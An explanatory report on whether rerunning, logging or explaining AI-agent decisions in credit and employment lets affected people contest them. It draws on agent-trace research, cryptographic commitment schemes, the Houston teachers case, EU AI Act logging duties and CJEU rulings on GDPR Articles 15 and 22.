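# Replay, explanation and the right to contest decisions made by AI agents

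## What it means to replay, explain and contest a decision

Banks, employers and public bodies have begun to hand decisions about people to AI agents, which are programs built on language models that look up information, assess it and act. An organisation can answer for such a decision by running the case again to show that the same result comes out, by giving reasons, or by letting the affected person challenge the decision before someone with the power to change it. Running the case again is often the easiest of these for the organisation, which raises the question of how far a rerun can supply the reasons or settle the challenge.

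Suppose a bank's agent refuses a woman a loan, and she asks why. The bank reruns her application ten times, gets ten refusals, and tells her that the system gives the same answer every time. She can now infer that her refusal was probably not due to chance in the software, and that another applicant with an identical file would probably have been refused too. She still doesn't know whether the debts in the file are hers, what rule the bank applied, or whether that rule is fair. If the file overstates her debts, all ten reruns used the overstated figure.

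A system can reproduce its decisions exactly even if it makes the same decision in every case. Han (2026), in *Governing Agentic AI in FinTech*, ran 32 real credit applications through a small language model with its randomness turned off. The model repeated its action on every case, and the records matched byte for byte. It had approved all 32 applicants, including 12 whom an older statistical credit model rejected.

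A system that gives the same result every time may still be unable to reproduce a past decision. Han refitted that older model on more data, without changing the code or thresholds, and compared the two versions. One applicant's risk score fell from 0.5580 to 0.5488, crossing the 0.55 threshold for denying credit, so a denial became a referral. Each version gave the same result in all ten of its runs. A bank that had kept only the newer version could truthfully report that its system was perfectly stable, but it could not reproduce the original denial.

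### How an agent reaches a decision

A language model continues a given text, called the prompt. *Building effective agents*, a guide by Claude's developer Anthropic, describes agents as language models that use tools in a loop, guided by feedback from their environment. The guide contrasts them with workflows, in which programmers set the order of steps in advance. An agent chooses its own next step, so if it is run twice on the same loan file, it may consult different records before reaching a decision.

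Willison's *How coding agents work* describes a process that also applies to the loan. An ordinary program, the harness, assembles a prompt from the bank's instructions, a description of the available tools and the application. If the model outputs a request for the applicant's credit file, the harness fetches the file and adds it to the conversation. The model keeps no memory between calls, so the harness sends it the whole conversation each time. The next output may request the bank's lending policy or a calculation of the ratio of debt to income. Eventually the model outputs a decision instead of a tool request, and the harness carries it out, for example by recording the refusal and sending the letter.

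A trace is the recorded sequence of an agent's inputs, outputs, tool calls and tool results in one run. Khatchadourian (2026), in *Replayable Financial Agents*, writes the tool part of a run as

[(t₁, a₁, r₁), …, (t_L, a_L, r_L)]

where each t is the name of a tool, a the arguments passed to it, r the result it returned, and L the number of calls, which can change from one run to the next. What happened and what the recorder kept may differ. Khatchadourian's own logs preserved tool names but did not consistently preserve arguments and results, and from names alone nobody can tell whether two customer lookups concerned the same customer.

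Even a full trace does not capture the model's internal reasoning. *NovaFabric* (Seyedkazemi Ardebili, 2026) presents a system for sealing traces against tampering and leaves that reasoning out of its scope. Many models write out reasoning before they answer, and a trace can record that text. But the text may not be faithful, meaning that it may not match what actually produced the decision.

Two settings control the randomness of a model's output. Temperature, as Anthropic defines it, controls the randomness of a model's predictions as it generates text. A random seed is the number that starts the stream of pseudo-random draws behind those predictions, so the same seed should yield the same draws. OpenAI's *Advanced usage* guide warns developers that outputs may differ from request to request by default, and OpenAI's *reproducible outputs with the seed parameter* offers only a best effort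 at repeatable sampling when a developer sets a seed. Not all providers expose these controls. Han found that Claude Opus 5 rejects any request that sets the temperature to zero.

### Frozen replay and live rerun

Engineers use "replay" for two operations with different purposes. In a frozen replay, software plays a run back using stored model outputs, stored tool results or both, so those parts cannot vary. In a live rerun, the agent works through the same case again, making new calls to the model and the tools.

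*The Log is the Agent* (Nakajima, 2026) describes a system built for frozen replay. The system stores every model response under a hash, a short fingerprint computed from the complete request. During replay, an identical request retrieves the stored response, and no model runs. Nakajima writes that determinism is a property of the log and "never a claim that running the agent is reproducible". A bank that replays a refusal with everything stored will therefore get a refusal each time. The replay lets a reader follow the steps in order, but it is no evidence that the agent would refuse the same customer if it were run again.

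An experimenter can also freeze the tool results and let the model answer live, which tests whether the agent would reach the same decision from the same information. Khatchadourian notes that the model may then request a lookup that the original run never made, for which no stored result exists, so the experimenter needs a rule for such calls. Seyedkazemi Ardebili froze only the model, serving every model response from storage without substituting stored tool responses, and only 2 of 10 tool-using workloads ran to completion.

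Anyone claiming reproducibility has to specify whether the result, the steps, or the historical decision was reproduced. Khatchadourian ran Claude Sonnet 4 three times on each of 50 invented data-repair cases. All three runs reached the same decision in 84% of cases, but called the same tools in the same order in 26%. In one case, involving a record with a negative trade price, the model quarantined the record in all three runs but called the tool that passes the matter to a human in only one, a difference that would not show up in a comparison of the final labels.

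### Three senses of "why"

The applicant's question has at least three meanings. She may want to know what caused the result, what rule it rests on, or what makes it acceptable. *Arguing with AI* (Diakopoulos, 2026) uses a refused loan to separate explanation from justification. The explanation is that her debt-to-income ratio exceeded a threshold. The justification is that lending above it would breach the bank's responsible-lending policy and expose her to debt she cannot afford. An explanation is an account of how a decision came about, and a justification is the grounds offered to show that it was right or permitted. The rule is relevant to both, because the system's use of the threshold is a fact about the run, while the threshold's authority comes from the policy behind it.

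Even with a readable trace, the cause of an agent's behaviour can be hard to establish. Published explanations of agent failures commonly rely on a judge who reads the finished transcript and names the fault. *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual* (Pakhomov and Nijkamp, 2026) argues that such explanations need experimental support. The investigator restores the agent to a point in the middle of its run, changes only the suspected part of the history, lets the agent continue, and checks whether its behaviour changes. Han ran a simpler test on the older version of the credit model, changing one factor at a time in the file of the applicant whose score had crossed the threshold. Each of three changes brought the score below 0.55 and turned the denial into a referral, as expected from the stated reasons. The bank's ten reruns could not have shown this because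 they repeated the decision without changing anything.

Ten refusals of one applicant do not reveal the rule behind them, because they are consistent with a rule about debt, a rule about postcodes, or a habit of refusing everybody. *The Case Against Explainability* (2023) adopts the legal scholar Frederick Schauer's point that a person who gives a reason normally cites a rule or principle broader than the decision itself. A bank that refuses one applicant for a debt ratio above its limit must therefore explain itself if it approves the next one with a higher ratio. A reason that names the rule may still not explain why the case falls under it. In *Record Sufficiency*, Brandes (2026) examined 25 statements of reasons that online platforms had filed under European law after restricting content or accounts. In 18 of them, no free text explained why the item fell under the rule.

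Whether a decision is acceptable depends on norms, so facts about the run cannot settle it alone. The applicant might accept the ratio and the threshold and still argue that a fair-lending norm overrides the bank's policy. *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability* (Huang and Grote, 2026) uses "justification" more broadly, to mean the case for deploying a model on a whole population, which covers its reliability, its fairness across groups and the legitimacy of using it at all. That case can be sound even when a particular refusal is indefensible. Brandes makes a related distinction about records, which can be true and complete even when the decision they describe is wrong.

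### Recourse and contest

Once she has an answer, the applicant can use it to seek recourse or to contest the decision. Recourse means changing what she can to get a better decision next time. Contesting means demanding that the bank review, correct or revoke the decision it has already made. Huang and Grote call recourse forward-looking and cooperative because the person accepts the decision as sound and adapts to it. They call contesting backward-looking and adversarial because she suspects an error that the institution may prefer not to find.

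Recourse and contesting a decision require different information. If a rejected job applicant learns that one more internship would have earned an interview, they can look for an internship. If they learn that the model would have granted the interview to an otherwise identical white candidate, they have strong grounds for a challenge but nothing they can change. Huang and Grote observe that the features useful for recourse and those useful for contesting tend not to overlap at all, because the suspect features are mostly ones that people can't change at will, such as race or age.

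Freiesleben, Meding and König (2026) formalise the difference in *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability*. Let x be the applicant's true features, p(x) the probability that a person with those features repays, and c the cut-off the bank has chosen. By its own standard, the bank should lend if p(x) > c. But it doesn't know p and may not know x. It has an estimate p̂ from a trained model and the features x̃ in its file, and it lends if p̂(x̃) > c. The decision can therefore go wrong because the file is wrong, the estimate is wrong, or the features omit something decisive about her. Rerunning the same model on the same file computes p̂(x̃) again and returns the same refusal in all three cases.

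Huang and Grote distinguish evidence sufficient to trigger a review from evidence sufficient to overturn the decision. For a customer contesting a bank's decision, a payslip that contradicts the income on file might well be enough to trigger a review. To overturn the decision, she would probably have to show that the correct income puts her above the cut-off, and for that she needs the bank's rule or its model.

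### Who the evidence is for

Han remarks that an execution trace that satisfies a bank examiner may not satisfy an applicant the bank turned down. Engineers and applicants also need different things from a trace. An engineer tracing a fault after an update wants every call, in order, with its arguments. Nakajima's demonstration run, which produced investment memos on three companies, left a log of 671 events, including the records of 103 model calls. A log like that is excellent for debugging, but a refused applicant would need expert help to find the one line in it that misstates her income.

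Auditors and regulators need to know whether they can trust the record and whether the agent followed its policy. *Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) lists what this requires of an agent system: recoverable actions, coverage of the system's whole lifecycle, a way to check behaviour against policy, attribution of responsibility, and intact evidence. A cryptographic seal helps keep the evidence intact, but it doesn't show whether, for example, the income in the record was correct in the first place. Seyedkazemi Ardebili also concedes that whoever holds the signing key can seal a false record.

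American courts, as Brandes recounts, judge a public agency on the grounds it gave when it acted and distrust reasons that appear later. An account produced by rerunning an AI agent six months after a decision might be just what an engineer needs but carry little weight with a judge, who has to guard against reasons supplied afterwards that were not the basis for the decision.

A rejected loan applicant can use an explanation such as "the loan would have been approved if your income were $5,000 higher", but it would be of little use to an auditor checking whether the bank treats all its applicants alike. It is less clear whether the explanation would be enough for her to appeal with. Lyons, Velloso and Miller (2021), in *Conceptualising Contestability*, leave open whether an explanation that helps someone decide to contest is also enough for the review that follows.

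### Five views

People who agree that the bank owes the applicant more than ten identical refusals disagree about what else it owes her. Defenders of reproducibility argue that the same rule should apply to everyone, and that outsiders can check this only if they can reproduce the result. Advocates of a right to explanation believe she is entitled to be told how the decision was made, though lawyers disagree about whether the GDPR, the European Union's data protection law, gives her that right. *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell, 2017) proposes counterfactual explanations, which state what change in the facts would have changed the result, but grants that a person can contest a decision without any explanation. Under administrative law, a decision-maker should state the grounds it acted on at the time it acts. Others favor procedures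 such as appeals and outside checks. *Contestable Black Boxes* (2020) argues that contesting a decision involves its social and legal setting as well as its explanation.

These views differ on what a matching replay proves about a past decision, whether an agent's stated reasons are the ones that produced its action, and whether the people affected can use what they receive.

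## The case for reproducibility: the same rule applied to everyone

Repeating a loan decision ten times and getting the same refusal does little to explain it to the applicant, but defenders of reproducibility worry first that the bank may never have applied its rule to her. A loan officer could have singled her out. The bank could have tightened the rule after seeing her name, or relaxed it for a friend of the manager with the same debts. Requiring the bank to give reasons offers little protection against this, because a dishonest bank can recite its official policy as easily as an honest one.

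Kroll, Huey and colleagues (2017), in *Accountable Algorithms*, call the assurance she lacks procedural regularity. An authority achieves it by deciding every case under a set of rules announced beforehand and consistently applied. The idea comes from American due process law, which requires rules to be general and not designed for individual cases. For a computer system, Kroll and colleagues break it into four guarantees:

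- The same rule produced every decision.
- The authority fixed and recorded the rule before it knew whom it would be deciding about.
- Anyone who holds the rule and the inputs to a past decision can compute its result again.
- No interested party controls any random choice.

Kroll and colleagues think publishing the program is often harmful and seldom enough to provide these guarantees. Tax evaders could use a published audit rule to avoid audits, and a lender could expose its trade secrets and its customers' finances. If the rule came from machine learning, the code shows how the system learned but not what it learned from the data. An applicant who reads the published code still can't tell whether the bank ran it on her case. A log can't prove that the bank did, because whoever keeps the log can rewrite it.

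### Sealing the rule before the decision

Their alternative starts with a cryptographic commitment, the digital equivalent of a document in a sealed envelope. In a simple version, an agency takes the text of its rule, r, picks a long random number k as the opening key, and publishes

C = H(r, k)

where H is a hash function, so that C is a fingerprint of the rule and the key together. Outsiders cannot work back from C to the rule. The random key stops them from guessing, since without it anyone who suspected one of a few possible rules could fingerprint each of them and compare. If a court later orders the agency to open the envelope, the agency hands over r and k and the court recomputes the fingerprint. Nobody can feasibly find a different rule and key that give the same C, so an agency that used a discriminatory rule cannot show the judge a neutral one. Kroll and colleagues suggest publishing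 C in a newspaper or the Federal Register, the US government's official journal, to establish its date.

The agency seals the inputs to each case in the same way. If the rule involves chance, as in a lottery or a random tax audit, the program also needs a random seed. An agency that picks its own seed can try different seeds until one benefits the people it favours. The seed should therefore combine numbers from several sources, such as a public dice roll, a number the applicant writes on her form, and a number the agency committed to earlier.

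Commitments alone are not enough, because the agency might have sealed gibberish or might refuse to open the envelope, and an observer would know that something was wrong but not what. Kroll and colleagues therefore add a zero-knowledge proof, which convinces someone that a statement is true without revealing anything else. Suppose a woman wants to convince a colour-blind friend that two balls, which look the same to him, have different colours. He hides them behind his back, swaps them or doesn't, then shows them again and asks her whether he swapped them. If the balls were the same colour, she could only guess, and her chance of being right twenty times in a row would be less than one in a million. After twenty correct answers, he can be confident that the colours differ without learning which ball is which colour.

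Cryptographic proofs use random challenges in a similar way. The agency has by now published commitments to the rule f, the inputs x, the seed s and the result y. It then proves that

y = f(x, s)

for the contents of those envelopes, without opening any of them.

### A lottery with six applicants

Kroll and colleagues apply the method to the Diversity Visa Lottery, through which the US State Department grants 50,000 immigrant visas a year. Some applicants suspect that the department favours certain people, and winners can face reprisals at home from people who assume they earned their visas by collaborating with American agencies. The department could not easily disprove either belief, because its software took random numbers from the operating system and a second run would have produced different winners. In the 2012 lottery, programming errors led the department to announce incorrect results.

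A toy version has six applicants, numbered 1 to 6, and two visas. The rule is to multiply each applicant's number by the seed, divide by 7 and keep the remainder. The two applicants with the lowest remainders get the visas. Before the draw, the department publishes commitments to this rule, to the numbered list of applicants and to a secret number, which is 5 in this example. Someone then rolls a die in public and gets 3. To find the seed, the department adds the two numbers, divides by 6 and adds 1 to the remainder. Here 5 + 3 = 8, which leaves a remainder of 2 when divided by 6, so the seed is 3. The rule then gives applicants 1 to 6 the remainders 3, 6, 2, 5, 1 and 4, so the visas go to applicants 5 and 3.

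Suppose an official wants applicant 2 to win. Seeds 1 and 4 would both do it, and he would find one within a few tries if he could choose the seed himself. But he sealed his number, 5, before anyone rolled the die. The person rolling the die can't steer the result either, because she doesn't know his number. The official could switch to the two highest remainders, which would let in applicants 2 and 4, but then he could not prove that the sealed rule gave that result. If he swaps the numbers of applicants 2 and 5 after the roll, his list no longer matches the sealed one. If he ignores the draw and declares applicant 2 a winner, he has no valid proof.

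Kroll and colleagues cite a real case of such fraud, in which an employee of an American lottery association installed software on the computer that controlled its draws and used what he learned to buy winning tickets.

The method does not catch every fraud. The official could add invented applicants before sealing the list and, if one of them won, give the place to anyone he liked. Kroll and colleagues concede this and note that techniques from secure electronic voting can address it, though not easily.

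A bank could use the same scheme for loans. It would seal its lending rule once, seal each customer's file and result, and give a refused applicant the key to her own file. She could then check that the debts in the file were hers, and the proof would show that the bank had applied the same sealed rule to her file as to everyone else's. If the bank only reran the decision in private, however many times, she could not confirm either point.

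### The Houston teachers

In 2014 nine teachers and their union sued the Houston school district because they could not check the scores that could lead to the loss of their jobs. The US District Court for the Southern District of Texas' *Amended Summary Judgment Opinion* (2017) sets out the facts. The school district rated teachers partly with a statistical model, licensed from the software company SAS, that compared growth in their students' test scores with the statewide average. SAS then divided each teacher's score by its standard error, a measure of statistical uncertainty, and teachers with a ratio below −2 received the lowest of five ratings. In 2012 the school district made low scores a ground for not renewing a contract and set a goal of retaining no more than 15% of the teachers it rated ineffective.

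SAS kept its code and methods as trade secrets. Even the district could not see how SAS calculated the scores (Education Week, 2017). The district admitted that it did not verify them and that any teacher who tried to replicate her own score would fail. The teachers' expert also failed, despite having far more access to the code than a teacher would get. Even a teacher who found a mistake could not get it corrected promptly, because the district would have had to pay SAS to rerun the analysis for everyone, which might have changed every other teacher's score. The court concluded that no score could be verified without the data behind all of them.

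The court relied on an earlier case about two air traffic controllers who lost their jobs over urine drug tests. The samples no longer existed, so the controllers could not have them retested, and an appeals court held that due process entitled them to test the samples for themselves. The description they had received of the laboratory's methods and the chance to cross-examine its director were not enough. The Houston court applied the same reasoning to the teachers' scores. Even an exact rerun by SAS or the district would not have let the teachers test the scores themselves.

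The court's May 2017 decision was narrow. The district had asked for summary judgment, a ruling in its favor without a trial. The court refused on one claim, procedural due process, because on the evidence before it the teachers had no meaningful way to ensure that SAS had calculated their scores correctly, and so could lose their jobs by mistake. It granted the motion on every other claim. It did not order SAS to disclose anything, and wrote that when a public agency bases high-stakes employment decisions on secret algorithms incompatible with due process, the remedy is to overturn the policy and leave the trade secrets intact. The parties settled that October, before trial. The American Federation of Teachers said that the settlement in practice ended dismissals based on these scores in Houston, since the district had no contractor able or willing to meet the court's standard.

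Sealed rules and zero-knowledge proofs might have met part of that standard without exposing SAS's secrets. SAS could have committed to its program and proved that the program produced each teacher's score. But the court defined an accurate score as one the vendor calculated by its own method, from the right data, with properly tested software. A proof cannot show that someone entered a student's test result correctly. A program with a bug would also pass the proof check, as long as SAS had sealed that version and run it on everyone.

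A bank whose agent runs on another company's language model could end up in the Houston district's position. It would have to answer for results it cannot reproduce, because the model version used in the case belongs to a supplier.

### What the EU AI Act requires

European law requires less than proof. The EU AI Act's *Article 12* requires high-risk AI systems, including those for hiring and credit scoring, to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The law firm Mishcon de Reya's *Article 19 Automatically Generated Logs* and *Article 26* reproduce the rules on keeping these logs. Providers, which develop the systems, and deployers, which use them, must each keep the logs they control for a period appropriate to the system's purpose, and for at least six months unless another law sets a different period.

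Article 12 also lists three purposes for the logs: identifying situations in which a system may present a risk or undergo a substantial modification, supporting the provider's monitoring after sale, and supporting the deployer's monitoring in use. Helping an affected person challenge a decision is not one of them. The article prescribes minimum contents only for remote biometric identification, where the logs must include the times of each use, the database searched, the input that led to a match and the people who verified the result. It does not specify whether a loan agent's log must hold enough to reproduce a refusal, and it does not require anyone to preserve the version of the model that made the decision.

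An applicant may benefit from the logs indirectly. The deployer's other duties, summarised in the European Commission's *Article 26*, include telling people that they are subject to AI-assisted decisions and cooperating with authorities. Bodies that enforce fundamental rights, such as equality authorities, can request documentation kept under the Act when they need it for their work. Six months is a short time for any of this to happen. The Houston teachers sued in 2014 over a system the district had introduced in the 2011–12 school year, and logs from that first year could have been gone by then if they had been kept for only six months.

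As of December 2026, none of these logging duties applies. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the sensitive uses listed in the Act's Annex III, which include hiring and credit, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products covered by EU safety law. A system already on the market on the relevant date is exempt until someone significantly changes its design. The exception is systems intended for public authorities, whose providers and deployers must comply by 2 August 2030. A bank that deploys a loan agent in November 2027 and never significantly changes its design might therefore never have to keep these logs under the Act.

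### A bad rule, perfectly applied

A rule could pass every check in the visa lottery and still be one that no one should use. Australia's Robodebt scheme would have passed, because it applied its unlawful calculation consistently, and so would Han's language model, which approved everybody. The Houston teachers lost on this point. They argued that the scores were volatile and biased against teachers of certain kinds of classes, so even a correctly calculated score was no rational basis for dismissal. The court replied that the Constitution requires only a loose standard of rationality, which lets governments use "blunt tools which may produce only marginal results". A teacher who won the right to check how her score was calculated could therefore still be dismissed on the basis of a poor formula.

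Kim (2017), in *Auditing Algorithms for Discrimination*, makes a similar objection to Kroll and colleagues. She argues that the causes of bias often lie in social processes outside the code, so constraints that a designer sets in advance cannot guarantee that bias is absent. A lender could use a zero-knowledge proof to show that an applicant's score would have been the same if she were a man, but her score might still depend on something correlated with gender, such as a career break.

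Kroll and colleagues concede much of this. They write that procedural regularity does not guarantee good policy, and that a program proved to match its specification may still be unlawful because the specification is. They leave open what makes a rule discriminatory. They also admit that seeing the rule does not replace reviewing an individual decision. They add that their methods can be too inefficient for some applications, and that designers must build them in from the start because they cannot fix a poorly designed system afterwards. The last two concessions matter a great deal for agents, because the method works only if the designer records as an explicit input everything the system takes from its environment. For a loan agent, that includes every credit file and policy page that its tools return.

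They reply that the other questions depend on this one, because it is fruitless to examine whether a rule was fair if nobody can establish which rule produced the decision. A court can also trace a sealed rule to the other decisions it produced, so if one applicant proves that the rule is unlawful, the court can identify everyone else it affected.

The same argument applies to explanations. Suppose the bank says it refused the woman because of her debts. An investigator could test this as Han did, by changing the file and running the system again, but the test works only on the version that refused her. Han's refitted credit model would have been useless for testing the original denial, because it had never denied that applicant. Unless someone has kept the system that made the decision, the bank's explanation is very hard to check.

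This is a strong argument for preserving the system, but it applies only to claims about how the system produced the result. Without rerunning the system, the woman can use a payslip to show that the bank had her income wrong, and her lawyer can cite a statute to show that the lending rule is illegal.

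## The case for explanation: the dispute over Article 22 of the GDPR

Supporters of a right to explanation argue that people can't correct mistakes they don't know about. A bank that refuses a loan knows which data it used and how, but the applicant doesn't. She can use a payslip to correct the bank's record of her income only if she knows it is wrong, and her lawyer can challenge the lending rule only after finding out what it is. In Europe, the dispute is over whether a few lines of the GDPR, which has applied since May 2018, oblige a bank to explain a particular decision to the person it concerns.

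### What the regulation provides

Article 22 gives people a right not to be subject to decisions "based solely on automated processing" that have legal effects for them or affect them in a similarly significant way. Recital 71, one of the explanatory paragraphs that precede the articles, gives the automatic refusal of an online credit application as an example. An organisation may still automate such a decision if a contract with the person makes it necessary, a law authorises it, or the person explicitly consents. When it relies on a contract or on consent, it must offer safeguards that include "at least" the right to have a human intervene, to express one's point of view and to contest the decision, but the article does not mention an explanation.

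Articles 13 to 15 require the controller, the organisation that decides why and how to process someone's data, to give people information. Under Articles 13 and 14 it must do so when it collects data from them, or soon after it obtains their data from someone else. Under Article 15 it must inform anyone who asks, normally within a month. For automated decisions, all three articles use the same words to require "meaningful information about the logic involved", together with the significance and envisaged consequences of the processing. "Logic" might mean how the bank's system treats applicants in general, or how it treated this particular applicant.

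Only Recital 71 mentions explaining a decision. Its list of safeguards repeats those in Article 22 and adds a right "to obtain an explanation of the decision reached after such assessment". A recital can guide a court's reading of the articles, but it can't create a duty on its own. The bank's lawyer can therefore point out that the legislators left the explanation out of the binding text. The applicant's lawyer can reply that the words "at least" in Article 22 leave the list of safeguards open, and that the recital shows how to complete it.

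### A right to an explanation, or only to be informed

Goodman and Flaxman (2017), two researchers at Oxford, first circulated *European Union Regulations on Algorithmic Decision-Making and a "Right to Explanation"* in 2016, soon after the GDPR was adopted. Writing mainly for machine-learning researchers, they argued that the regulation would in effect let people ask for an explanation of an algorithmic decision about them. They based this on the requirement to give people meaningful information about the logic involved. They thought an explanation should at least show how the inputs relate to the predictions, so that someone could tell, for instance, whether the model is less likely to recommend a loan for a member of a minority.

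Goodman and Flaxman's paper made the phrase "right to explanation" famous, but it contains little legal argument. The GDPR wording it relies on does not mention a decision already made. A bank could also answer the paper's question about minorities without opening the applicant's file, so even the explanation the paper describes might not tell her why the bank refused her.

Wachter, Mittelstadt and Floridi (2017) replied in *Why a Right to Explanation of Automated Decision-Making Does Not Exist*. They distinguish explanations by subject (how a system works in general or why it made a specific decision) and by timing (before or after the decision). The bank can tell the applicant how its model works before she applies, but it can explain a refusal only after making it. They then check each part of the GDPR that might contain a right to an explanation of a specific decision.

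Wachter and colleagues base their case on Article 22 on its drafting history. In 2014 the European Parliament voted for a version whose binding text included a right to "human assessment and an explanation of the decision reached after such assessment". In the final negotiations, legislators kept human involvement in the article but left explanation only in the recital. Wachter and colleagues infer that they did so deliberately. They argue that Articles 13 and 14 can't supply the right either, because the controller has to provide the information those articles require when it collects the data, before any decision. Article 15 is harder for their argument, since a person can use it after a refusal. They answer that it repeats the wording of Articles 13 and 14 and should have the same meaning, and that "envisaged" consequences lie in the future. They conclude that the GDPR creates only a limited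 "right to be informed" about how a system works. They regret this and recommend that legislators add a real right to explanation.

The drafting history is good evidence that Article 22 does not by itself contain a right to explanation. It also shows how the recital became ambiguous. In Parliament's version, "such assessment" clearly meant the human's assessment, so the person would have received an explanation of the human's decision. The final recital mentions no human assessment, so the phrase could cover the machine's decision, the human's, or both.

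The argument about Article 15 is weaker, because identical words can require different information at different times. Before someone applies, a bank explaining its logic can only describe the system. Once it has refused her, it also has a particular result to explain, and nothing in the article's wording excludes that explanation.

### Explanation as a condition of contesting

Selbst and Powles (2017), in *Meaningful Information and the Right to Explanation*, focus on the word "meaningful" in Article 15. They argue that the information must be meaningful to the person asking for it, who usually has no technical training. It must also be useful to her, most obviously for exercising her other rights under the GDPR, including the right to contest. A description of the system would meet neither requirement if it left her unable to say what was wrong with the decision to refuse her.

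They also criticize the distinction Wachter and colleagues draw between explaining the system and explaining the decision. If a model always gives the same output for the same input, a complete account of the model, combined with the applicant's data, determines her result, so fully explaining the system would also explain the decision about her.

This works for a fixed scoring formula, but less well for an agent, whose steps may differ from one run to the next. The applicant could learn from a complete description what such an agent could have done, but she would still need to know what it did in her case. The argument from purpose still holds, and is if anything stronger, because a general description of an agent is an even poorer basis for a challenge than a general description of a formula.

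Mendoza and Bygrave (2017) reach a similar conclusion from Article 22 itself. In *The Right Not to Be Subject to Automated Decisions Based on Profiling*, they compare the right to contest with a right of appeal. For the right to be more than a formality, somebody has to hear the appeal and consider its merits, and a fair appeal arguably requires the decision-maker to give reasons, at least within limits. On this view, the right to contest already implies a right to explanation, so the legislators did not need to write one into the article.

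The inference from a right to contest to a right to an explanation is plausible but not conclusive. A bank could let the applicant contest by having an employee decide her application afresh, with any documents she wished to add, and never explain the first decision. She might win, but she would have to guess which documents to bring, and if the employee used the same wrong credit file, the new decision might repeat the mistake. The limits of Article 22 also apply to the argument. The right to contest in Article 22(3) does not cover decisions authorised by law, for which the authorising law has to provide the safeguards, and none of the article applies once a human has a real part in the decision.

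### The objection that explanation is the wrong remedy

Edwards and Veale (2017) focused more on whether a right to explanation is worth having than on whether it exists. Their *Slave to the Algorithm?* lists practical obstacles. Article 22 covers only decisions that are solely automated and significant, which leaves out many that people complain about. The explanations that computer scientists can produce for complex models might not match the legal meaning of "logic". An explanation of one person's case is more useful to that person than a description of the whole model, but it may not reveal discrimination, which shows up only across many cases.

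Edwards and Veale's larger worry is that a right favours people with time and money if it depends on individuals asking for an explanation, understanding it and pursuing the matter. They compare it with consent to data collection, which is meant to give people control but in practice leads them to tick boxes without reading. They use the term "transparency fallacy" for the belief that individual explanations will hold powerful organisations to account. They would rather rely on other parts of the GDPR, such as certification and the duty to build data protection into a system's design. Article 35, for example, requires an organisation to assess the risks before it begins systematic automated evaluation of people as a basis for significant decisions, whether or not anybody complains.

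The GDPR does impose the duties Edwards and Veale cite, and probably few refused applicants will send an access request. But an applicant whose file contains somebody else's debts can't learn this from a risk assessment made before launch. Edwards and Veale's argument shows that individual explanations are a poor way to police a whole system. It gives no reason to deny an explanation to a person who asks for one, and they do not propose abolishing the right.

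### SCHUFA: a score can be a decision

The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU), whose interpretation of EU law binds national courts, dealt first with who makes the decision. *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), usually known as the SCHUFA judgment, arose after a lender refused a loan to an applicant, OQ. SCHUFA, Germany's main credit information agency, had given the lender a score that estimated the probability that OQ would repay. OQ asked SCHUFA for the data behind the score and for the deletion of entries that OQ considered wrong. SCHUFA disclosed the score and outlined its method, but withheld the factors and their weights as trade secrets. It also said that it only supplied information and that the lender made the decision.

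If SCHUFA was right, nobody owed OQ the information. The agency would have made no decision, so Article 15's rules on automated decisions would not have applied to it, and the lender could not explain a calculation it had never seen. To avoid that gap, the court read "decision" broadly. It held that calculating the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it when making, carrying out or ending a contract. The German court that referred the case had found that lenders refused almost every consumer loan application when the score was low.

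The judgment also settled an old dispute among scholars over whether Article 22(1) prohibits automated decisions from the start or merely lets people object to them. The court held that it prohibits them, and as the law firm Bristows explains in *Who is making the (automated) decisions?*, the prohibition applies even if nobody invokes it. An organisation that automates a significant decision therefore needs to qualify for one of the three exceptions before it starts. The court left it to the German judges to decide whether a German statute on scoring provided an exception.

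SCHUFA partly addresses Edwards and Veale's complaint about scope. A bank can't escape Article 22 by having an employee sign off on decisions that a supplier's score determines. It is harder to say how the test applies to an agent that takes dozens of steps, some of which shape the result without deciding it.

### Dun & Bradstreet: the procedure and principles actually applied

The question that had divided the scholars came before the court in a dispute over a phone contract. A mobile operator in Austria refused to conclude or extend a 10-euro-a-month contract with a customer, CK, because of an automated credit check by Dun & Bradstreet Austria. The blog post *Credit reference agencies, consumer profiling and the GDPR* (2025) notes that her credit score was good, so what Dun & Bradstreet had told her about her creditworthiness seemed to contradict the check that led to the refusal.

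CK complained to the Austrian data protection authority. An Austrian court later held in a final decision that Dun & Bradstreet had infringed the GDPR, because it had neither given her meaningful information about the logic involved nor properly explained why it couldn't. The City of Vienna was responsible for enforcing that decision but declined to act because it believed the company had already done enough. CK went to court again, and the Vienna court asked the CJEU what information the company owed her.

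In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (27 February 2025), the CJEU sided with those who had found a right to explanation in the GDPR. The court compared the language versions of Article 15, some of which have "useful" or "relevant" where the English has "meaningful" information, and treated these senses as complementary. It also considered the purpose of the right of access. People use it to check that their data are correct and that the processing is lawful. They also need it to express their point of view and contest a decision under Article 22, which they can't do properly without understanding the reasons for the decision. The court concluded that Article 15 entitles a person to an explanation of the "procedure and principles actually applied" in using her data to reach a specific result, such as a credit profile.

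The court's ruling places the right to an explanation in Article 15, as Selbst and Powles had argued, and justifies it by the right to contest, much as Mendoza and Bygrave had. The ruling contradicts Wachter and colleagues' claim that the regulation requires only a general account of the system, but it is consistent with their observation that Recital 71 can't create a right by itself, since the court used the recital to interpret a binding article.

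The judges also said that the explanation must be concise, transparent, intelligible and easily accessible, which are the GDPR's general standards for informing people. Neither a complex mathematical formula, such as an algorithm, nor a detailed description of every step in the automated process meets these standards, because a layperson can't follow either. The controller can't use the complexity of its system as an excuse. According to the CJEU's press release, the customer must be able to understand which of her personal data the company used in the automated decision.

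The court added that, in a case like CK's, the Vienna judges might find it sufficient to tell her to what extent a change in her data would have led to a different result. This is close to a counterfactual explanation. The court offered it as one way to comply with Article 15 in a profiling case and did not say that it would always be enough.

Dun & Bradstreet had relied on trade secrets, and the court did not dismiss the concern. If a company believes that an explanation would expose a protected secret, it must give the disputed information to the data protection authority or the court, which weighs both sides' interests and decides how much the person may see. Data Protection Hub's *CJEU, judgment of 27 February 2025, C-203/22, Dun & Bradstreet Austria* describes this as a procedure behind closed doors. A company can no longer settle the question by declaring the information secret, nor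 can a national law decide it in advance. Austrian law generally denied access where it would endanger a trade secret, and the German data protection blog datenschutz-notizen points out that the judgment makes this rule incompatible with EU law.

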